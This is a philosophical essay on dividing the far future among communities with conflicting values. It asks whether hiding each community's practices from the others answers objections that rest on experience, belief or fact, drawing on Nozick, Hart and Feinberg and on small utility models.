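# Settlements in Which Communities Cannot See One Another, and Objections to What Exists Unseen

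## Dividing a future among communities that do not see one another

People with conflicting values can sometimes live well by living apart. A settlement is an agreement that divides territory or resources among communities with different values and lets each community run its own region as it likes. Political philosophers have imagined settlements among towns and islands, and writers on the very long-run future imagine them among star systems and galaxies, where there is far more to divide and most of it is too far away for anyone to visit.

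Some proposals also limit what the communities learn about one another. In the extreme version, called mutual non-observation, no information about any region reaches any other. The reasoning is that people often object to how strangers live even when the strangers take nothing from them, but a person who never finds out about a practice seems to have nothing to be upset about. An objector, here, is someone who disvalues what goes on in another community's region. The usual argument for dividing the future mostly leaves objectors out.

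### Why rivals might prefer to divide

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitat to end that suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of winning control of the whole future. If total victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0, fighting on is worth 50 on average to each side.

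But the ecologists care more about species diversity and big, majestic animals than about the number of termites. So the welfarists can offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of everything. Tomasik guessed that the ecologists would rate this at about 60, and the welfarists would also get 60, both for certain.

Dividing the future benefits sides with diminishing returns, since each can use its share for its most important concerns first. An agent with increasing returns would rather gamble for everything. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, a coin-flip for all the matter *M* in the reachable universe is worth *M*²/2, while a guaranteed half of it is worth only *M*²/4. Tomasik thought such agents were rare.

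Tomasik's two sides have to bargain over the same ecosystems. They could do better if they wanted different places. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, describes such a deal. In its example, most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. Under the deal, the majority keeps our own galaxy, the Milky Way, and builds the society it wants there, while the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach and fill it with as much wellbeing as possible. Each group gets a future close to the best it could have hoped for, and the utilitarians might achieve this through trade even as a small minority.

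MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible when some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. One way to satisfy both is to split the galaxies between the groups. Another is to combine what they value. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they can build a single society of very blissful and very wise beings.

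The Milky Way example works only if the common-sense majority regards galaxies full of maximised wellbeing as, at worst, worthless. Something worthless to a group scores zero for that group, so the group does not mind if it fills other galaxies. If the majority thought those galaxies were an atrocity, a splendid Milky Way would not bring it anywhere near its best possible future, because something it cared about would be going badly almost everywhere else.

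Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* models a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill his galaxy either with simulations of himself or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each values his own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and places almost no value on other people's simulations. If everyone switches from simulations to the shared good, each person gets a million times as much of it as his own galaxy could provide, and is a thousand times better off by his own values than if everyone had kept to simulations.

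The same people value the shared good wherever it exists, including in galaxies they will never visit. It is hard to see why they would care only about the good things in those places. Someone who is glad that people flourish in a galaxy she will never see could just as well be sorry that people are miserable in one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion of threats also depends on people who object to what others do with their own resources. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat lots of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's other main doubt about trade is that compromise may gain two groups little over keeping their own shares, if both want as many resources as possible for very particular purposes. Annie and Bob, who both prize worship but of different deities, have little to offer each other. This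 doubt is less relevant here because it assumes that each group is at worst indifferent to the other's share, whereas an objector gives that share negative value.

### Earthly versions, and what crosses a border

The best-known political version is Robert Nozick's. In *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. He asks the reader to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner and Emma Goldman living together in any utopia ever described in detail. He proposes instead a framework in which people found, join and leave communities as they please, and nobody may impose a vision of the good life on anyone else. A community's rules can be as strict as its members will tolerate, and may restrict books or sexual behaviour in ways that the framework's government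 may not.

Nozick reached the framework through a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world, populate it, and leave it for another. In that experiment, one community affects another only by drawing away its members. Actual communities "impinge upon one another", so he gave the framework a central authority to prevent invasion and seizure, settle conflicts they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave.

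He argued that a person in a nation can know that nonconformists exist without having to confront them, and that even if this knowledge makes the person very unhappy, the nonconformists have not harmed him or violated his rights. He thought small face-to-face communities were different because people there cannot avoid direct confrontation with what offends them.

Nozick also sorted utopians by what they want for everyone else. Existential utopians want their pattern of life to exist somewhere, so that those who wish can live by it. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everybody to adopt theirs. Imperialistic utopians would force everybody to adopt it, and they will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them. Nozick was content to leave them dissatisfied. But an objector may have no wish to run her neighbours' lives and want only one practice to stop. She is an existential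 utopian about nearly everything and an imperialist about one thing, and it isn't obvious that Nozick would be right to leave her dissatisfied too.

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a similar scheme, with more detail about borders. A wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands, and any group of like-minded people large enough to sustain a colony can found one there. A united government, UniGov, bans war between communities and enforces the ban with a joint military. It also deals with physical spillovers, so a community whose carbon emissions threaten to destroy others must stop emitting. Finally, it prevents what Alexander calls memetic contamination. No community may broadcast a kind of media at another that wants to avoid it, and each community decides how much informational contact it has with the rest.

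The rule about media partly achieves mutual non-observation by protecting people from media they do not want to receive. An anarcho-primitivist island can keep televisions out, but it has no say over televisions on the next island. Nor can any community shut itself off completely, because UniGov requires every child to take a class about the other communities and how to leave for one of them. Nozick had noticed the same difficulty. Parents might not want their children to know about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but a right to leave is of little use to someone who has never heard of anywhere to go.

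Both schemes police armies, and Alexander's also polices carbon and broadcasts. Neither counts disapproval of what other people do at home as an effect that crosses a border. A more recent proposal draws this line less clearly. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends Nozick's minimal state to self-governing star systems, with a superintelligent AI in each to enforce a short universal code. It lists three "huge negative externalities" that one rogue system could impose on the others. Two are physical: a wasteful race to grab resources, and an accident or attack that destroys everything in reach. The third is the creation of astronomical amounts of suffering.

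Suffering inside one star system does not harm its neighbours the way carbon emissions do. Calling it an externality suggests that outsiders have a stake in what exists in somebody else's region. One could instead justify the ban by the victims' claims, regardless of how outsiders feel, and that may well be the better justification. Either way, the suffering would exist even if nobody outside learned of it.

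### Adding blocked information

*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 online essay, combines dividing territory with blocking information. It sorts human values into two clusters. Mundane values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, can be satisfied with human-sized quantities of things and concern the near future and nearby places. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are always better satisfied by more resources, wherever those are. The essay therefore divides the cosmos into shells around the Earth. The innermost shell is the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out are much longer lives, then material abundance, then simulated worlds and non-human minds. In the outermost shell, matter takes whatever form best realises somebody's idealised values, possibly with no one there to experience anything. Firewalls keep news of the outer shells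 from reaching the inner ones.

The author gives this future a likelihood of about 5% and is more confident that it would be a good one. A footnote sets out the bargain in numbers. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources, and *y* the share of distant resources, that goes to exotic values. The two sides then score:

- mundane: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic: *x* + 100*y*

An equal split of everything gives each side 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, each gets 100. Two standard solutions from bargaining theory, the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, select the second division.

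Neither formula includes a term for what the other side does with its share. Suppose the mundane side abhors what the exotic side does. Since distant galaxies are nearly all there is, the penalty can depend on those alone: the mundane side loses *d* points if the exotic side gets all of them, and proportionally fewer if it gets less. The mundane score becomes 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*) − *dy*. An equal split is now worth 50.5 − *d*/2 to the mundane side, and the stratified division 100 − *d*, so its gain from the bargain shrinks from 49.5 to 49.5 − *d*/2. The gain falls to zero at *d* = 99. At *d* = 60 the mundane side still does better by agreeing, but its score of 40 is far from a utopia.

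*Stratified Utopia* appeals to the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle, which holds that in the best future no one should mourn the loss of anything. One commenter replied that the real difficulty for this principle is that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". The commenter wrote that someone who thinks the natural world is a hell of suffering cannot compromise with someone who thinks that life in an environment run entirely by AI is a kind of torture for everyone in it.

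The author replied that the compatibility claim covered only values people actually hold. People who see wild nature as a hell tend also to care about scale and the far future, so they would care much more about the distant galaxies than about the Earth. The author admitted having no good answer for a value that scores −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 otherwise, but thought such a value rare. Conflicts over sacred sites seemed more common. Some people would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make room for it. The commenter still objected that some people hate wild nature and others revere it, so somebody loses in any given future.

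The reply works better in one direction than in the other. Someone who abhors wild nature and receives the distant galaxies may be able to live with the Earth's wild animals, because the Earth is a tiny part of the total. But someone with ordinary values who lives on Earth may be horrified by what fills the other 99% of the cosmos. If she cares about scale, she objects to nearly everything that exists, and if she doesn't, a single instance would have been enough to horrify her. The Temple Mount is a different sort of problem, because two groups there want the same hill.

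Dividing territory leaves one kind of conflict unresolved. Suppose community A abhors a practice that community B values. Under their settlement, B keeps the practice inside its own region, and nobody from A has to take part in it or pay for it. A still objects, and redrawing the border won't help because A does not want B's land. Someone then proposes that A never see B's region, which would rule out visits, signals and news. Neither community seems to lose much under this proposal, since B carries on as before and A never wanted to see the region anyway.

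In the formula above, the proposal reduces *d* to zero if *d* stands for A's reaction to what it sees and hears, but doesn't change *d* if it stands for how A values what happens in B's region. A might object to witnessing the practice, to knowing about it, or to its happening at all, and would probably use the same words in each case. It is therefore unclear whether never seeing B's region again would remove A's objection or only keep A from finding out that the objection still applies.

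## Three kinds of objection, and what hiding does to each

How much a seal helps A depends on how B's region enters into A's preferences. A world is a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* describes everything in A's region, including what its members see, feel and believe, and *b* describes everything in B's region, including whether B follows the practice A abhors. A's utility, *U*(*a*, *b*), is higher for worlds A prefers. The practice can lower it through what A perceives, through what A believes, or directly.

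### Perceptions, beliefs and facts

An objection is experience-based if it depends on *b* only through what A perceives or feels. If two worlds differ in what B is doing but give A exactly the same perceptions and feelings, A has no preference between them. A town's complaint about the smell of a tannery is experience-based if a tall enough chimney would end it.

An objection is belief-based if it depends on *b* only through A's credence, the probability A assigns to the practice occurring. If A is equally sure in two worlds that B has stopped, A ranks them equally, even if B has stopped in only one of them. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022) surveys economists' models of such preferences, in which people care directly about their own or others' beliefs. The models cover emotions, reciprocity, self-esteem and concern for one's image.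 A diner who would feel guilty about leaving a smaller tip than the waiter expects has a preference of this sort.

Distress at merely knowing about a practice is also a feeling, but it belongs with the belief-based objections here because it comes from a belief. A seal can relieve it only by changing that belief.

An objection is state-based if it depends on *b* directly. This means there are two worlds with the same *a*, including all of A's perceptions and beliefs, and A prefers one of them because B's region is different. The other two kinds of objection are about *a*, because A's perceptions and beliefs are events in A's own region and B matters only as a cause of them.

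*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could learn what people value, gives an example of a state-based preference. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is going on in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide. When the pictures show mass graves, she ranks those worlds low. She wants there to be no genocide, whether or not she ever hears about it, but the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

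Another essay, *Geometric UDT*, shows how to write down such a preference. For each location *L*, let puppy(*L*) be the proposition that there is a puppy at *L*. A puppy lover's utility could be the number of these propositions that are true. Replacing puppies with the practice and adding a minus sign gives the utility of someone who objects to every instance, wherever it is and whether or not anyone sees it.

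The essay calls values "nosy" if they extend to worlds other than the valuer's own, and "nice" if they don't. (One commenter thought "nice" a bad name for neighbours who don't care if everyone around them is being tortured.) It considers two possible worlds, equally likely, only one of which is real. People in one value rainbows and people in the other value puppies. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to rainbow lovers, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to puppy lovers. An AI must choose a plan before it knows which world it is in:

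| Plan | Expected value, nice values | Expected value, nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Each world gets what its people value | 95 | 95 |

If people have nice values, meaning they care only about their own world, the AI should give each world what its people want. But rainbow lovers with nosy values also care about rainbows in the puppy world, and the winning plan is then rainbows everywhere. That plan completely ignores the puppy lovers, so *Geometric UDT* recommends bargaining between the two sets of values instead. The conflict arises even though no one in either world could ever observe the other.

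### What a seal changes

A seal that works ends experience-based objections, since nothing B does can reach A's senses any more.

Hiding has a less helpful effect on beliefs. A keeps its existing credence that B carries on the practice, and loses the means of revising it. That credence reflects anything A learned during the negotiations. If the treaty names a practice that B may carry on, A knows about it from reading the treaty. Even a vague treaty can be informative. Suppose A starts with a credence of 0.5 that B means to carry on the practice, and thinks B would ask for a seal with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.3 if it didn't. When B asks, A's credence rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

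A seal can also preserve an objection that rests on a mistake. A may believe that B's animals suffer terribly when they don't, and a single visit would have settled the matter. The thing A objects to may not even exist. *The Pointers Problem* uses the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If A objects to B's practice because A thinks it torments the ghosts of the dead, and there are no ghosts, then nothing in *b* corresponds to what A fears. A might have worked this out by talking to B for long enough.

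A seal leaves state-based objections untouched, because it changes what A knows and the objection is about what B does. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a small formal model with the same structure. An agent's utility depends on a variable in its environment that it can only infer, never observe directly. The agent can also use a "delusion box" to set its own observations to whatever it likes. Using the box would change what the agent sees without improving the variable it cares about, and would deprive it of observations that help it predict its environment. A seal blanks out A's observations instead of faking them, but the same reasoning applies. If A's objection is state-based and A can still do something about the practice, A should want more news from B's region.

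### Pulling belief and fact apart

In ordinary life these objections are hard to tell apart, because people usually believe in a practice when it is going on and stop believing in it when it ends. To separate them, ask A to choose between two outcomes:

- B stops the practice, but A goes on believing that it continues.
- B continues the practice, but A believes that it has stopped.

A sees nothing of B's region in either case. If A picks the first outcome, it cares more about the fact than the belief, and if it picks the second, the reverse is true. An objector who only minds witnessing the practice has no reason to prefer either outcome.

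A commenter on de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) devised a more personal version. Your best friend is dying. If he swallows Pill A, he will recover, but you will be convinced for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet him again. If you swallow Pill B, he will die, but you will believe he recovered and moved to another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumed you would choose Pill A. If so, your wish for your friend to live is mainly state-based, even though his death would also cause you a lot of pain.

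Answers to questions like this can mislead. Another commenter on the same essay asked whether you would kill someone for $100 if you could then have the memory erased and never find out. One person replied that the offer wasn't credible, since making the consequences disappear would surely cost thousands. Someone who answers this way has rejected the terms of the question, so the answer doesn't show which kind of preference they have. A might also reject the terms if it doubts that B has really stopped.

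A third commenter suggested that people who say they would die to save others may enjoy thinking of themselves as that sort of person as they say it. A might likewise choose the first outcome because it would feel complicit while choosing the second.

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where other people's condition affects one's own welfare, from commitment, where one acts for a reason other than one's own welfare. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. As Peacock explains in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (2019), Sen tested for commitment by asking whether the person would have made the same choice if she had not expected it to be best for her own welfare. So one can ask A whether it would still choose for the practice to stop if that choice felt no better, or felt worse. If A would, the good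 feeling was not its reason for choosing.

Sen's concept of sympathy is close to a belief-based preference but narrower. On Peacock's reading, sympathy has to connect one person's welfare with another's actual welfare, so a person cheered by a false belief that someone else is happy does not have sympathy in the strict sense. A belief-based preference works the same way whether the belief is true or false.

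### A worked example

Suppose A loses 10 points of utility if it sees the practice, 4 points times its credence that the practice occurs, and 6 points if the practice does in fact occur. Its loss is

10*s* + 4*p* + 6*t*

where *s* is 1 if A sees the practice and 0 if not, *p* is A's credence, and *t* is 1 if the practice occurs and 0 if not.

Suppose the probability that B carries on the practice is 0.5. With an open border, A finds out either way. If the practice occurs, A sees it, is certain of it, and loses all 20 points. Otherwise A loses nothing. A's expected loss, the average weighted by probability, is 10 points.

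With a seal, A sees nothing, so its credence stays at 0.5. It loses 2 points from its belief and an expected 3 from the practice itself, or 5 in total.

If A also forgets that the practice is possible, its credence drops to 0 and only the 3 points remain. A community can forget more thoroughly than most individuals, since the people who signed the treaty will die and their children need never hear of the practice. (This could not happen on Scott Alexander's islands, where every child has to take a class about the other communities.)

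Secrecy may also make the practice more common, for instance because outsiders can no longer check on it. If the probability rises to 0.9 and A foresees this, the expected loss under the seal is 9.

| Arrangement | Seeing | Believing | Occurring | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open border, probability 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Sealed, probability 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sealed and forgotten, probability 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
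| Sealed, probability 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9 |

The seal alone does not reduce A's average loss in the "believing" column. With an open border, A is certain of the practice half the time and certain of its absence the other half, so its average credence is 0.5, the same as behind the seal. This assumes that A's distress is proportional to its credence. If A is instead little troubled by a mere possibility and suffers badly only when nearly sure, so that it loses 4*p*², its average loss is 2 with an open border and 1 with the seal. If a lingering doubt is almost as bad as certainty, so that A loses 4√*p*, its average loss is still 2 with an open border but about 2.8 with the seal.

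In the original example, A's expected loss is 20 points times the probability of the practice with an open border, and 10 points times that probability behind a seal. The seal is therefore worth having unless secrecy more than doubles the probability. Secrecy can't more than double a probability of 0.5, so even the last row of the table is better than the first. But it could easily do so if the probability started at 0.1.

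An objector with only the last component loses 6 points if the practice occurs, and doesn't mind seeing it or believing that it occurs. With an open border, the probability of the practice is 0.5 and the expected loss is 3. The expected loss is still 3 with a seal that doesn't change the probability, but rises to 5.4 with a seal that raises the probability to 0.9. This objector gains nothing from the seal, so it is worse off than with an open border if the seal raises the probability at all.

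A's estimate can rise because of something A has learned or because of something the treaty will cause, and the difference matters here. B's request for a seal raised A's credence to 0.75 and made every option look worse, but sealing was still the better choice, with an expected loss of 7.5 compared with 15 for an open border. The request was bad news about B, but turning it down would not have improved matters. But the extra probability that secrecy itself creates counts only against the seal, because A can avoid it by refusing to sign.

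### Wanting not to be deceived

So far, A's belief-based preferences have concerned only what A believes. A may also care whether its beliefs are true, and concealment can frustrate that preference. The preference is still about A's own beliefs, but it also depends on *b*, since the same belief can be true in one world and false in another.

A plain seal leaves A ignorant without deceiving it. A thinks there is a 50% chance that the practice is going on, which is the right estimate given its evidence. After forgetting, A will be confident and wrong half the time. Suppose A loses a further *d* points whenever the practice occurs and A is sure that it doesn't. The expected loss after forgetting is then 3 + *d*/2, which is more than the 5 points of the plain seal if *d* is greater than 4. An objector who cares this much about the truth should accept the seal and refuse to forget.

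Carers of people with dementia face a similar choice. Scientific American's *Cypher's Choice* describes a woman who has forgotten that her husband is dead and asks for him. Her carers can tell her the truth, which puts her through the same bereavement day after day, or say that he is at the office. Critics call such lies degrading and point out that patients may be upset if they discover the lie in a lucid moment. The article suggests advance directives, in which people specify while still lucid how they want to be treated later.

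A treaty that includes forgetting is like an advance directive if A understands and agrees to it. A may then have consented to being wrong. If B arranges the forgetting on its own initiative, B is like a carer who lies without having asked, but B lacks a carer's excuse because B is the one that benefits.

### The argument premise by premise

The case against using a seal to meet a state-based objection can be set out as follows:

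1. A has a state-based objection to the practice. Holding *a* fixed, A prefers worlds without it.
2. A seal stops information from travelling from B's region to A's. It does not itself stop the practice.
3. The seal does not make B less likely to carry on the practice.
4. When signing, A should judge the treaty by the worlds it is likely to lead to, using the preferences that A has at that time.
5. So the seal does not reduce the expected loss from A's state-based objection, and it increases that loss if secrecy makes the practice more likely.

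Premise 1 is true of only some objectors, and the false-belief test helps identify which ones. Premise 2 just describes what a seal is.

Premise 3 can fail, because some people do offensive things largely for an audience, and a seal takes the audience away. If B burns A's holy books to provoke A, it may lose interest once A can't see it. Extortion works the same way. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them, she has less reason to carry out the threat when Bob could never learn whether she did. Suppose a seal lowers the probability of the practice from 0.5 to 0.2 in this way. The objector who cares only about the fact then also does better, with an expected loss of 1.2 instead of 3, but only because B's conduct has changed. I don't expect this to be common, since most communities presumably value their practices for reasons that have little to do with provoking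 their neighbours.

The remaining disputes are mostly about premise 4.

### Whether A's later contentment settles it

B might point out that a few years after signing, hardly anyone in A will be thinking about the practice. They will be busy with their own affairs and content with the treaty, so B might ask what they still have to object to.

De Blanc's essay attacks a general version of this reasoning, which holds that your decisions depend on the outside world only through your mind, so your utility must be a function of states of mind, and you can choose only by comparing the experiences you anticipate. De Blanc replied that this confuses the mind that makes the decision with the mind the person expects to have later. The inputs to a decision must be in the first mind, but they don't have to come from the second. They can represent any feature of the future, such as how many people there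 are or how many of them have ice cream cones. In the same way, when A's members sign, they can predict both that B will carry on the practice and that they themselves will have stopped worrying about it, and they can care about the first prediction.

A commenter objected that an agent only has access to its own sense data, so it must ultimately compute any judgement about the world from its perceptions. That seems right, but these are the perceptions A has already had when it signs, and they are its evidence about what B will do. It doesn't follow that A is trying to improve its future perceptions.

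*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* illustrates the point with an artificial agent that has two options. The first leads to a bad state of the universe but leaves the agent falsely believing that things are excellent. The second leads to a state that is fairly good. The agent takes the first option if it chooses by what it will later believe, and the second if it chooses by what it now expects to happen.

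The objector who loses 6 points only if the practice occurs can face this choice. Suppose it seals the border and forgets, and the probability of the practice rises to 0.9. It will later believe it has lost nothing, but its expected loss as judged at signing is 5.4, compared with 3 if the border stays open. If it chose by how content it would later be, it would accept the treaty that is worse by its own values.

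A commenter on that essay doubted that a rational agent could ever recognise such an option, because it would have to conclude that the option leads to both a bad state and an excellent one. The reply in the discussion was that the agent only has to conclude that the state will be bad and that it will later think otherwise. This is not a contradiction, because the agent holds the two beliefs at different times. But something has to cause the later mistake, and in the treaty it is forgetting. Without it, A's members would go on assigning 0.9 to the practice, and they would be content only if they didn't think about it much.

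Contentment still has value. A may well want a quiet life, and the example already counts that wish in the points A loses by seeing the practice and believing it exists. It also credits the seal with all of those points that it saves. B's argument would count the same peace of mind again, to cancel a loss that doesn't depend on A's peace of mind.

A's behaviour after signing isn't good evidence that the objection has gone away either. Once the border is sealed, A can do nothing about B's region, so the practice subtracts the same amount from *U* whatever A does next. A therefore makes every later decision just as it would if it had never objected. *The Pointers Problem* similarly observes that our choices can't show how much we value the happiness of people we will never interact with, because our choices never affect it.

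The case is harder to judge if the objection itself dies out. Descendants who have merely forgotten the practice would presumably object again if told about it, but those who had come to think it harmless would not. The founders can still count the practice as a reason against the treaty when they sign, since it is their consent that B needs. But a treaty may last a very long time, and they can't be sure they speak for everyone who will live under it.

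### Whether A can lose by what never affects it

One could also object that the 6 points are not real. If nothing in B's region ever reaches A, then A's members live the same lives whether or not the practice goes on, so it is hard to see how they could be worse off.

Philosophy Now's *You Wont Know the Difference So You Cant Make the Choice* makes a related argument about pills that leave a person either in the real world or in a perfect imitation of it, much like Nozick's experience machine. Someone takes one of the pills and wakes up. The laws of physics seem the same, his senses all work, and everyone he asks assures him that the world is real. He can't tell which pill he took, and the essay concludes that there was never a meaningful choice to make.

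This conclusion goes too far. The person can't tell the difference afterwards, but he could tell the pills apart when he chose, and he knew what each would do. People often make choices whose results they will never be able to check, as a parent does when buying life insurance.

The objection about welfare is better, but the argument above doesn't need to deny it. The 6 points record how A ranks worlds and needn't measure any damage to A. Sen's category of commitment covers choices people make for reasons other than their own welfare. A could agree that the practice makes its own members' lives no worse and still refuse to sign a treaty that permits it, because A never claimed to be hurt.

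The objection does matter in deciding what the settlement should take into account. If a settlement should only aim to make people's lives go well, and unseen facts can't affect how well a life goes, then perhaps it should leave out A's 6 points. Whether it should is a separate and difficult question. But leaving them out would overrule A's objection, and B could no longer say that hiding the practice had satisfied it.

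### Objections of more than one kind

Most real objections probably mix these kinds. Someone who opposes bullfighting may find it revolting to watch, feel miserable on days when she knows a fight is taking place, and want the bulls left alone whether or not she ever hears of them. She may not know how much each contributes to her objection, because she has never had to separate them.

The false-belief test can measure part of the mixture. In the worked example, A loses 4 points if B stops but A is sure that the practice continues, and 6 points if the practice continues but A is sure that it has stopped. A therefore prefers the first outcome. If B instead stops only with probability *r* while A stays convinced that the practice continues, A's expected loss is 4 + 6(1 − *r*). This equals the 6-point loss from the second outcome when *r* is 2/3, the ratio of the belief weight to the state weight.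 If A would switch to the second outcome as soon as *r* fell below 0.95, its concern about the fact would be only slightly greater than its concern about the belief. If A preferred the first outcome until *r* fell to 0.1, almost everything that remained of its objection behind a seal would be about the fact.

A's decision about the treaty reveals much less. Peacock discusses a similar difficulty in Sen, whose first definition of commitment covers any choice that a person expects to leave her with less welfare than some available alternative. Suppose someone helps a stranger in order to feel better, knowing that an afternoon at the beach would have made her feel better still. Her choice seems to count as both sympathy and commitment. Peacock resolves this by looking at her reason for acting, because a committed choice can have any expected effect on her welfare, from the best possible to the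 worst. Likewise, A might refuse a treaty because it couldn't bear to know about the practice or because it thought the practice should not exist, and the refusal would look the same.

Signing is no easier to interpret. The mixed objector in the example would accept a seal that left the probability at 0.5, because an expected loss of 5 is better than one of 10. Of that remaining loss, 3 points would still come from its objection to the practice itself. B could offer to help A forget, which would reduce A's expected loss by another 2 points, or to halve the probability of the practice, which would reduce it by 2.5. A should prefer the second offer if it believes B, but behind a seal it could not check whether B had kept its word.

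## Distress at merely knowing what others do

Merely knowing that something happens distresses many people, even when they don't witness it and it doesn't affect them in any other way. This distress depends on what they believe, so a community that never found out what its neighbours did would presumably escape it.

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about distress at merely knowing what others do, because it bears on whether the state may punish what people do in private. They were writing about the law of a single society, so any conclusion about sealed regions is an inference from their arguments.

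### Indecency and private immorality

In 1957 a British committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The judge Patrick Devlin objected that a society may use the criminal law to protect its shared morality. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered him in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). Hart defended the spirit of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others.

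Hart separated the immorality of an act from its indecency. Sex between husband and wife is not immoral, but it affronts public decency if they have it in the street. Homosexual sex in private was immoral by the conventions of the time, but it was not indecent, because nobody had to see it. The Romans assigned morals to the Censor and public decency to the Aedile. Hart thought a liberal could let the law deal with indecency without letting it deal with immorality as such.

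Hart's most detailed example was bigamy. In England a married man could set up house with a second woman, pretend to be married to her and celebrate with champagne and a wedding cake without breaking the criminal law. He committed a crime only if he went through a marriage ceremony with her. Hart argued that someone could support this law as protecting religious people from a public act that desecrates the ceremony. The law would then punish the bigamist for the offence he gives in public rather than for his private life.

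People can be upset merely to learn that a practice they strongly condemn goes on in private. If the law protects feelings, it isn't obvious why it should ignore this distress. But if it did protect people from it, every strongly condemned practice would become punishable.

Hart saw some force in the reply that distress at merely knowing others are acting wrongly isn't really harm, except in a few hypersensitive people whom the thought makes ill. He also saw some force in the reply that it is harm, but too slight to justify the misery that enforcing sexual morality causes. His main objection, though, was that nobody who values individual liberty can accept a right to be spared this distress. He argued that if distress at believing others are acting wrongly is harm, so is distress at believing they are doing something you don't want them to do. Punishing people for causing such distress would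 amount to punishing them because others object to what they do. People would then be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to, and Hart thought that liberty hardly worth having.

The problem would be worse in a large settlement. Suppose 100 communities sign it, and each independently has a 2% chance of being seriously distressed by the thought of any given practice. The chance that none of the other 99 objects to something your community does is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. With 1,000 communities, it is about two in a billion. If every community had a right to be spared this distress, almost every practice would be forbidden.

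Hart's argument assumes that protecting people from distress at others' conduct means stopping the conduct, but a seal would block news of it instead. One reason Hart gave for allowing bans on public displays was that the offender remains free to do the same thing in private, if he can. A seal extends this reasoning by treating a whole region as a private place. It still restricts liberty, since people from B can't visit A, publish there or preach there, but B can keep the practice even if A finds the thought of it upsetting.

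### Seeing and knowing

Conway's *Law, Liberty and Indecency* (1974) argued that Hart's position is "quite untenable" in so far as it rests on the distinction between private immorality and public indecency. A defender of the distinction might say that people who are upset merely to know that there are homosexuals in their community are victims of their own psyches, so their distress is their own fault. Conway replied that the defender could say the same of someone who takes offence at a naked person in public.

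Conway also quoted John Wilson, who compared indecent exposure to wearing pink shoes or having blue hair. If somebody wanted a law against blue hair because it interfered with his Sunday walk, we would tell him to look the other way. Wilson thought it significant that we don't give the same answer to people who object to indecent exposure.

Hart had noticed that the line was sometimes a fine one. Desecrating a venerated object shocks only people who hold certain beliefs, and he defended a ban on doing it in public because the offender could still do it in private, "if he can". Conway thought those three words showed that Hart attached little importance to this liberty, but couldn't see what other morally relevant reason Hart might have for treating public and private acts differently.

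If distress at seeing something and distress at knowing about it should be treated alike, the law could protect people from both or from neither. Someone who chose neither would have to explain what to do about car graveyards, industrial smells and a neighbour who practises the trumpet at three in the morning. Conway was inclined to think that these problems could all be overcome, but claimed only that Hart was wrong.

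Conway's criticism is weaker against a seal than against Hart. A can ask to be protected from both seeing and knowing about B's practice, and B can agree without giving the practice up. The liberty to do something in private is also worth more to a community with its own region than to a person with only a bedroom. A religious minority that may not hold processions in public cannot hold them at all, whereas a community behind a seal can hold them in its own streets. All this assumes that A's complaint is about its distress.

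### Profound offence

Joel Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985), the second of four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law, examined what such complaints are about. Feinberg was a liberal in Mill's tradition, but he accepted that the state may prohibit some conduct because it offends people. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, explains that Feinberg modelled offence on nuisances such as foul smells and piercing noises, which may do no lasting harm but take over a person's attention and make it hard to do anything else. Feinberg asked readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse.

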